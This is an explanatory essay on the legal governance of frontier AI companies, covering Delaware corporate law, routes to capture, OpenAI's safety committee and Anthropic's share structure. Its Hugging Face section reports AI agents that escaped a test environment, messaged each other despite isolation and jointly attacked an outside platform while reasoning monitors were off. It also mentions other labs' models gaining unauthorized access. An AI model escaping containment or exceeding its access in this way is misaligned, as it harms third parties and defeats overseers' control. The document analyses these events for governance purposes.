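# Legal requirements for the corporate governance of frontier AI companies, and whether they can prevent capture

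## Who controls an AI company, and what capture would mean

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who makes decisions inside a company and who can overrule them. At most companies, this matters mainly to investors. Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their governance also determines who decides what those models do, and for whom.

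Capture happens when one person, group, owner or government gains control of a company and uses it for purposes that its governance is meant to prevent. Partly for this reason, US law has long required banks, defense contractors and listed companies to have certain internal checks. Proposals to require the same of AI developers build on ordinary corporate law, which already gives some people control of a company and lets others challenge that control.

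### How control runs through a corporation

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders, under a rule called the internal affairs doctrine. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law puts a board of directors in charge of a corporation, and every other state has its own version of that provision, according to Open Casebook.

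Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and by default the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, even with less than half of them. The directors manage the business or oversee those who do. They hire and fire the chief executive, who runs the company day to day with the other officers. At an AI developer, their decisions include which models to train, who may use them and which uses to refuse.

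Shareholders can change the board, but they cannot give orders to the engineers. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director at any time, without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders need cause unless the charter waives that requirement. If one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

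A shareholder's voting power need not match their claim on profits. A charter may give some shares many votes and others none, or let a single class elect particular directors. Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026 according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), does both. One share gives its co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and another lets a trust elect most of the board, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neither share carries any right to profits. Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder is also based on votes. It covers anyone with a majority of the voting power or a right to install a majority of the board. It also covers anyone who holds at least a third of the votes and has enough managerial authority to wield the same power as a majority holder, which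 could describe a founder who is also chief executive.

The charter (in Delaware, the "certificate of incorporation") is the founding document that a company files with the state. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* allows the charter to contain almost any rule about the powers of directors and shareholders that does not conflict with state law. Bylaws rank below the charter and cover details such as meetings and officers. Shareholders can always change the bylaws, and directors can too if the charter lets them.

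Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the corporation and those it serves, who in an ordinary company are its shareholders. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what management gives them. But courts step in only for gross negligence, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*, and a charter can spare directors from paying damages for carelessness. Under the stricter duty of loyalty, directors may not put their own interests first or have the company break the law to make money, and no charter can excuse them from liability if they do. If most directors have no conflict of interest and act carefully and in good faith, the "business judgment rule" keeps courts from second-guessing their decision, even if it turns out badly.

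The duty of loyalty would prohibit a director from diverting a model to a private side business. It does much less to prevent a decision that is lawful, well informed and profitable but dangerous to people outside the company. A statute requiring checks on such decisions could partly change that. Loyalty includes a good-faith effort to see that the company obeys the law, so directors who ignored a required check would risk breaching their fiduciary duty as well as the statute.

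An independent director is a board member with no job in the company and no tie to it that could sway their judgment, though each legal regime has its own test. In Delaware, if the board of a listed company determines that a director meets the stock exchange's criteria for independence, courts presume that the director is disinterested in any deal the director is not a party to. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption, and nomination by an interested person is not enough on its own. A founder could therefore pick every director who counts as independent.

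Legal power over a chief executive may also be hard to use. OpenAI's board, then the board of a nonprofit, removed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. Within days, Altman had returned and that board was being replaced, as Caputo recounts in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). Whether or not they were right to dismiss Altman, the directors had the authority to do so but could not keep him from returning.

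### Four routes to capture

Tarn Systems, an invented company, is a Delaware corporation whose AI models are among the strongest in the world. Its charter forbids covert political work and spying on private citizens, and a committee of three directors must approve any unusual use of a model.

Tarn's founder is its chief executive and holds 40% of the votes. If the holders of three quarters of the votes attend the annual meeting, the founder has a majority of the votes present and can fill the committee with friends. A few months later, the founder uses an unreleased model to write and target anonymous messages against a senator who wants to regulate Tarn. The committee approves the project as research.

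Investors could capture a company by attaching conditions to funding. Suppose Tarn is short of money for computing, and a group of funds offers $30 billion on condition that it delete the ban on spying from its charter, because a buyer for surveillance software is waiting. The board recommends the amendment and the shareholders pass it, all lawfully. Real pressure from investors is usually more diffuse. ABC News, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expected the demand for profits after Anthropic's listing to test its commitment to put humanity's benefit first. Pushing for higher returns can count as capture only where a company's governance places something above returns, because the structure of an ordinary company invites investors to do exactly that.

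A foreign state might buy a 15% stake in Tarn through a chain of funds, none of which carries the state's name. The stake comes with a contractual right to name one director, who reads the board papers and learns what the next model can do. The director also argues for building a large data center in the foreign state, where power is cheap. Once the center opens, local officials order its staff to hand over a copy of the model.

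Tarn's home government can pressure the company without buying a stake in it, because it is Tarn's largest customer and issues the permits for its power plants. An official tells the chief executive that the contracts and permits will lapse unless Tarn supplies a version of its model that compiles files on the ruling party's opponents. The directors find it hard to refuse because they owe their loyalty to the company, which would lose half its revenue.

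A defense against one of these routes can make another easier. Extra votes for the founder would keep the funds and the foreign state from outvoting the founder, but would also leave the founder accountable to almost nobody. A government veto over large share sales would stop the foreign purchase, but would also give officials more leverage the next time they wanted a favor from Tarn. Independent directors probably help most against a founder and may help least against a government, which can pressure them as easily as it can the executives.

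### Why AI may raise the stakes

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A chief executive who wants a covert campaign needs writers, analysts and engineers, some of whom may refuse, resign or call a journalist. If models can do the work, the leader needs fewer willing people, and each refusal is less of an obstacle. By Caputo's account, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by October 2024, less than a year after the board changed. Such departures hurt a company while skilled researchers are scarce, but they would hurt less if models did the research. At least one developer is working towards that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their successors, as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

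It is uncertain how much replacing employees with AI would weaken the check that employees place on a company's leaders. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, so a model might refuse where an employee would have. But the people who control the company also control the training and can change what the model refuses. Frontier models still run in large data centers with human staff, who may notice an unusual computing job and ask about it. Employees also do not reliably restrain a leader, since many agree with the leader's aims or own stock in the company.

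The problem is worse before a model is released. Developers use their strongest models internally first, and some models may never go on sale. During that period, most customers, journalists and outside researchers cannot examine the model, and nearly everyone in a position to object is on the company's payroll. A safety review that begins only at release would miss an executive's earlier private use of the model.

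### Where a check can come from

The checks that might stop any of this differ in where they get their legal force, and so in who can take them away.

A company can quickly add a check to its own charter and fit the rule to its business. The weakness is that the charter can be amended. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the board proposes a change and the holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it. Careful drafting can make this harder. A class of shares gets its own vote on any change that would harm its special rights, so a body that holds such a class can block its own abolition. If the charter requires a larger majority for some action, only that larger majority can repeal the requirement. Still, anyone who wins over the board and gathers the necessary votes can remove the check from inside, as the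 investors did at Tarn. A check that exists only as company policy is even weaker, because management or the board can rewrite it without asking shareholders.

A company can't change the terms of an agreement with a public authority on its own. OpenAI's safety committee is backed by this kind of agreement with two state attorneys general. The authority can still agree to loosen the terms or fail to enforce them, so the strength of the agreement depends a good deal on who holds the office.

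A regulator or a government customer can instead make the check a condition of a license or contract. Banks accept such conditions to operate, and defense contractors accept them to handle classified work. The penalty for breaking the condition is simple, the loss of the license or contract, but it does not deter a company that can do without either.

A statute binds every company that fits its definitions, whether or not the company agrees, and only a legislature or a court can remove it. But it is the slowest kind of check to write and correct, and the legislators who design it may have their own reasons for wanting influence over the company.

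Most of the existing checks at AI developers come from charters or from agreements with public authorities, partly because the industry prefers it that way. In 2024, OpenAI and other technology companies argued for self-regulation in response to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed. Caputo replied that companies that want to regulate themselves must protect the people who check them internally from the chief executive, and that outside regulation would still be necessary.

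### Five questions to ask of every check

Caputo compared how far safety teams at AI companies and independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve could resist the executive above them. The same approach works for any check and involves asking five questions.

1. Who appoints the checkers? In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive chose the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities, after consulting the board. Caputo wanted the board to ratify the appointments.

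2. Who can remove them? The members of that group had no protection against dismissal. Leaders of the Federal Reserve, by contrast, served staggered 14-year terms and a president needed cause to remove them. The power to override a checker matters as much as the power to dismiss one: on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust that elects most of its directors.

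3. What can they see? OpenAI's board could veto management's decisions about a risky model, but it relied for its warnings on groups whose members the chief executive controlled. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a board that hears only management's version may be ill informed and still be safe from liability.

4. What can they block? Some checkers can only advise. The Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decided what to do with them. A committee of directors can hold much more power, because Delaware allows a board to delegate nearly all of its authority over the business, including authority to stop a release. It matters a great deal whether that authority also covers models in internal use.

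5. Who can sue if the company ignores them? Shareholders can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to enforce a charter or to hear a claim that directors broke their duties. An ordinary director's duties run to the corporation and its shareholders, so a citizen whom Tarn's model had spied on could not sue for their breach. The shareholders could, but they may have made money from the spying.

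## OpenAI and the safety committee secured by two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and a nonprofit board still oversees the company that builds its models. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the company from releasing a model. Since October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware have backed this power, so a public official can go to court if OpenAI weakens it.

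### How two attorneys general gained a say

Four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The nonprofit had full control of OpenAI's business at the time, so the investors had no vote. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to do so. If the directors had refused to reinstate him, they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

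In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The business would have become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity for health care, education and science. It would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of the plan's critics.

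The two attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI was a charity. A charity has no shareholders to monitor its directors, and its beneficiaries are usually too scattered to sue, so the law makes a public official responsible for oversight. California's charity supervision act gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets and for making charities follow their founding documents. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI notes that the act also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits everyone. Its beneficiaries are therefore "all of humanity", according to the Delaware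 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Control of a leading AI developer was arguably the most valuable asset OpenAI's nonprofit had. If its directors gave it away or sold it for too little, they could be wasting charitable property. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The final terms followed that October.

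This source of power is unusual. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, neither attorney general would have had a charity to protect, and OpenAI could probably have restructured without asking them.

### What OpenAI promised California

In the California memorandum, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and the nonprofit accepted conditions in return. Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit holds "Class N" shares that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but so can the other shareholders. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can dismiss a director, although they can't dismiss more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

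Paragraph 8 says the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests. Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion in its first quarter but might help someone attack a power grid. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $5 billion when deciding whether to release it, whereas directors of an ordinary PBC would have to balance the money against the danger.

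The duty's scope depends heavily on what counts as "safety and security", which the memorandum does not define. The duty covers whatever the SSC decides, but Not For Private Gain criticized it for not clearly covering other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. This gap also matters for capture, because a chief executive who used a model to influence an election could argue that the project was political and raised no safety issue.

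Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit and gives it oversight of safety and security in the development and deployment of models. The company must sign a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over its actions in this area. Bonta's office gets a copy of the contract and any important amendment. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders do not know exactly which actions need approval.

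Paragraph 10 bars the SSC's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, from the company's board, but he may attend every meeting of that board and its committees. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get about safety. The memorandum gives these rights only to the chair, so another committee member from outside the company's board would have to rely on Kolter or ask for separate access.

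Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Management writes those thresholds, so a committee that could only enforce them could do little about a danger that management had overlooked. The nonprofit must notify Bonta's office before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

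Paragraph 14 addresses the overlap between the two boards. When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit had one year to increase the number of such directors to two.

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a loss of its Class N rights. The 21 days begin only when the notice is complete, and the nonprofit pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review it. But the attorney general gets no veto, so an official who objected to a deal would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or find legal grounds to stop it. A foreign fund that bought a minority stake, as in the example of Tarn, might never trigger the notice requirement.

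Under paragraph 24, the Superior Court in San Francisco hears any dispute about the agreement. Neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

The nonprofit could still give up its power. Paragraph 2 lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to part with the Class N shares, and several of the other protections last only as long as the nonprofit holds those shares. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, but the memorandum does not forbid it.

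Some of the terms do not protect the public from dangerous AI. The first keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the introduction includes praise for the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state. An official can reasonably want jobs, but Bonta's office used its power over charitable assets to bargain for something else that California wanted. A less scrupulous official could use the same power to make worse demands.

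### How Delaware's terms differ

Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025, a day after the date of the California memorandum. In both documents, the main commitments are that the company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, that the SSC stay in the nonprofit with power to halt releases, and that the attorney general get advance notice of major governance changes. Only California's version includes the headquarters requirement.

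The difference in legal position is probably more important. California has a signed agreement and a court that both sides have accepted. Delaware is the state of incorporation, so its law defines the duties of the directors on both boards. Jennings could therefore accuse the nonprofit's directors of breaching their fiduciary duty even if they had kept every specific promise. Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could in principle step in if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, or if the nonprofit failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission.

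Having two enforcers also makes it harder for OpenAI, or for a government that wants a favor from it, to get the terms loosened, because both attorneys general would have to agree.

### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also led to delays. He reported no pushback from the company.

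That is more than many boards can show. But there is no public record of which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why, as Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a later review of OpenAI's compliance. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for a delay that would significantly hurt the business.

A harder case would arise if the SSC wanted to stop a model that the company badly needed to sell. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal. The two agreements require annual training for these directors on the different duties they owe in each role, but it is difficult to see how training could resolve the conflict for a director who has just approved a launch on one board and must now judge it on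 the other.

The company must have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who is independent. *Not For Private Gain* accepted that Altman was the only director employed by the company, but questioned whether the others were free of business ties. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs one of OpenAI's business partners. Altman also held personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The directors who are supposed to restrain the chief executive therefore often have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company, though this doesn't prove that anyone made a bad decision.

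Money could influence even a director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The restructuring left the nonprofit with about $130 billion of the company's shares, a 26% stake, and the right to more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this would tempt the nonprofit to favor speed when caution would be better for the public. A director could sincerely believe, for example, that a faster launch would pay for more medical research.

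Paul Christiano became the second nonprofit-only director on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who, while working at OpenAI, helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. Christiano did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and asked outsiders to judge developers by behavior they could verify.

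The *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed the appointment as the bare minimum, made during an uproar over safety. That seems a little harsh, since Christiano also joined the SSC and can now press these concerns from within. The critics' stronger objection is that two directors out of 11 can argue and publicly resign but can't outvote the other nine.

California's paragraph 14 calls for one "current" nonprofit director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. On a strict reading, an existing director should have left the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the two boards more than adding a newcomer did. Delaware's announcement calls simply for two directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that.

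The SSC may also lack staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit could demand more, because the company must provide the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what those are. But at the Musk trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If most directors share that view, they may see little reason to build a staff that could challenge the company's own safety teams.

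### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, so it was not a case of capture. But it showed that unreleased models inside the company could carry out an attack before anyone with the authority to stop it understood what was happening.

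Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, and a week passed before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's monitors for reading its models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

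At several points, someone could have asked the SSC whether the tests should continue. The public doesn't know whether anyone did, or whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said only that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident. The committee may have asked questions in private. But if it heard about the problem only after Hugging Face went public, its oversight of "development" had little effect in the weeks when it could have prevented the attack.

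The agreements partly explain this. The SSC's clearest power is to stop a release, and the company needs its answer before the launch, so the SSC has a natural point at which to intervene. Testing has no such point. The SSC can probably require safety measures then too, since its oversight covers development, but it first has to find out that something is wrong. An executive's secret use of an unreleased model would be even harder for the SSC to discover. The agents left traces that puzzled the engineers, but an executive could tell the engineers that the project was confidential.

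OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, covers models the company uses internally. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Not For Private Gain found that the newer document mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer framework, so the broader Preparedness Framework has less legal force.

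### Enforcement in court

Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now runs a rival AI developer, tried to enforce OpenAI's mission before either state went to court. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust and that Altman and others had betrayed it by building a business for private gain. A member of the public can't normally bring such a claim, but the federal court let Musk bring it as a donor. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in spring 2026.

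Musk lost because the jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted that finding, and the restructuring stayed in place. The outcome is therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission. It does show how fragile private enforcement can be, since enforcement depended on a donor who had enormous resources and a competing business, and who sued after the time limit had passed.

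The attorneys general do not need to have donated to OpenAI to investigate it. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware's Department of Justice served its own investigative subpoena about a year after it cleared the restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

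California sued OpenAI and its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, on November 16, 2026. A committee of the foundation was meant to supervise the company's safety work. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets officials stop conduct that endangers the community at large. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to take away profits from the risky practices.

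Neither ground depends on the memorandum. The complaint's introduction accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and misleading people about its safeguards, but does not accuse the directors of breaking their 2025 promises. Bonta could have brought a claim under the memorandum in the same San Francisco court. One likely reason he chose other laws is that violations of them are easier to prove. To show a breach of paragraph 8, the state might have to prove that directors considered money when making a safety decision. Under nuisance law, it can focus on the danger itself. California could bring the same kind of case against a developer that had never been a charity.

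According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office of California Attorney General Bonta that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. The memorandum requires OpenAI to make senior people available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and to supply timely information about its operations. If the allegation is right, those meetings did not give the state the information it needed when something serious went wrong.

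OpenAI denies that it ignores safety. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident, to stronger safeguards and to a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. OpenAI also says it has cooperated with Bonta's office, and it has asked California to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls. OpenAI's objection to being singled out is fair, because Anthropic and Meta models have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, but in this reply OpenAI does not explain what the SSC was doing in June.

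### What a statute could change

The nonprofit's board chooses the committee's members, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general secured Kolter as the first chair but have no say over who succeeds him. A statute could require a regulator to approve appointments, or require most members to come from outside the company's board.

The members' weak protection against removal may be the biggest flaw. The nonprofit must tell Bonta's office before it changes the SSC's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require notice before it replaces the members. A board that found Kolter and Christiano troublesome could leave the committee's powers untouched and appoint friendlier people, as long as the new chair wasn't on the company's board. Fixed terms and dismissal only for cause would make this harder. But these protections would help only if the members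 could withstand pressure like the staff's threat to leave in 2023.

Kolter sees what the company's board sees, which is much better than waiting for management to send a report, but the board itself may not know about an executive's secret project. A law could require the company's engineers to report serious incidents directly to the committee within a day or two, and could give the committee its own technical staff with access to records of how the strongest models are used. These measures would do more to counter a secret project than another seat at board meetings.

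The SSC's formal power to block a release is strong, and OpenAI has accepted delays in practice. A statute could expressly extend that power to training and internal use, and settle whether a government contract counts as a safety and security matter. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the SSC reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. The answer matters for capture by a government because a model built for a government customer may never go through an ordinary public release.

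If OpenAI ignored the committee, the nonprofit could enforce its contract with the company, and California could enforce the memorandum. Delaware could pursue the directors for breaching their duties. A person harmed by one of OpenAI's models has no rights under the memorandum. Legislators could let such people sue, although the company might then face many weak claims. Alternatively, they could set fixed penalties that an attorney general could seek without proving what the directors were thinking.

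The largest gain from a statute would be that it could cover frontier developers other than OpenAI. Bonta and Jennings had leverage over OpenAI because its founders had happened to choose a charity ten years earlier, and because the company needed the two attorneys general not to object at a particular moment. They had no such leverage over other frontier developers.

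## Public benefit corporation law and its test at Anthropic

To bind Anthropic to a mission, its founders made it a public benefit corporation (PBC) rather than a charity. Any Delaware company can adopt this form in its charter. At its expected value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would be the most valuable PBC in the world, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's 2026 stock market filing. Anthropic also added a trust and several unusual classes of shares because it thought the PBC form was not enough on its own.

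### What Delaware asks of a PBC's directors

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Section 365 requires directors to balance the public benefit, the stockholders' returns and the interests of people the company affects, but it doesn't rank or weight them.

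Suppose Anthropic could spend three more months testing whether a new model helps people make biological weapons, but would lose $4 billion in sales. Its directors could legally accept the delay to protect the public, whereas directors of an ordinary company would have to explain how the delay served shareholders in the long run. Anthropic's directors could also legally refuse the delay. Section 365 protects any informed, disinterested balancing decision unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Each choice would have the approval of some sensible people, so a challenge to either would probably fail.

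The statute also defines "disinterested" broadly, so owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when the board weighs profit against the public benefit. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, as Lichtenberg reported, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are directors. At the share price of late November 2026, each of the two held stock worth about $21 billion. That alone would not disqualify them from deciding whether to accept a lower share price for the sake of safety.

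Directors who get the balance badly wrong will rarely have to pay damages. If they have no conflict of interest, their failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says it does. A charter can excuse directors from damages for failures that are neither, which leaves a court order against the company as the main remedy.

A duty to several interests can even help someone trying to capture the company. A founder who wanted to lend a model to a friendly politician could describe the loan as a benefit to humanity. An investor who wanted to skip a safety test could cite the stockholders' returns.

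Section 366 requires a report to stockholders at least every two years. The report must give the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results and an overall assessment. The board therefore sets the goals, chooses the measures and judges the company's progress. A charter or bylaw may require more frequent reports, publication or certification by an outside body, but the statute requires none of these. An AI developer can release several generations of models in the two years allowed between reports.

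### Who can sue, and at what price

People outside the company have no claim if the directors ignore them. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If Tarn had been a PBC, the senator whom its founder attacked still could not have sued over how its directors balanced competing interests.

Under section 367, stockholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

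A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). A 2% stake was then worth $19.3 billion, so only a few very large investors could have sued, alone or together. Six months later Anthropic listed at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). A 2% stake would have been worth $30 billion at that price, but because Anthropic was now listed, the $2 million alternative applied. This made the value of the stake needed to sue almost 10,000 times smaller than in May. It took 24,097 shares at the listing price, and 22,495 at the closing price of $88.91 on November 20.

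Plaintiffs keep the $2 million in shares they need to sue, and many pension funds could meet that threshold without buying any. An advocacy group would have to plan ahead, however, because Section 367 leaves in place the usual conditions for a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. One of these is that the stockholder already owned shares when the disputed events took place.

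So at a listed PBC, a bigger obstacle than price is that everyone who can sue owns stock, and a suit to slow down a profitable model would probably reduce the value of the plaintiff's own shares. Stockholders have more reason to sue because the directors gave too little weight to profit. The protection for directors would help Anthropic defeat such a suit, which is a real advantage of the PBC form, but it would help just as much against a stockholder who argued that the company had neglected safety.

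### How a company stops being a PBC

A company can drop the duty by giving up its PBC status. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the approval of two thirds of the voting stock before an ordinary corporation could become a PBC. Legislators have since removed that rule, and the current subchapter on PBCs sets no special vote for becoming a PBC or ceasing to be one. The ordinary rule for charter amendments applies instead, so approval by the board and a simple majority of the votes is enough unless the charter requires more.

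xAI, the AI developer founded by Elon Musk, reportedly made the change without any public announcement. It started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the form. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. For more than a year, outsiders who thought the company had a legal duty to consider the public were wrong.

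Anthropic's founders have enough stockholder votes to pass an ordinary charter amendment, but the board would have to propose it first. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that changing the company's structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. Anthropic is therefore more firmly committed to the public benefit corporation form than the statute requires, though mostly because of its share classes and its trust.

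### Five classes of shares

In 2023, Anthropic explained why it went beyond the PBC form. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public can't. Although PBC status lets directors consider the public's interests, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the solution as a different kind of stockholder, with power over the board and no financial interest in the company.

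That stockholder is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of up to five trustees. The November 2026 listing added special shares for the founders and employees. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for investors, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
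| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

At most companies with unequal voting rights, a founder's shares carry a fixed number of votes each, so the founder's majority shrinks as the company issues more stock. The votes of Anthropic's Class F share instead grow with the number of Class A shares, which keeps the Class F share at 50.1% of the vote. If there are 10 billion Class A shares, it has about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic sells another 5 billion, that rises to about 15.06 billion. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, so their total is above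 50.1%.

A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F votes. If they can't agree, the votes follow the split among Class A holders, so the public in effect decides. While all seven founders remain, four must agree, which limits any single founder's power. That limit weakens as founders leave. The Class F share lapses only after there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days, so two of the last three, possibly the Amodei siblings, could control more than half the general vote.

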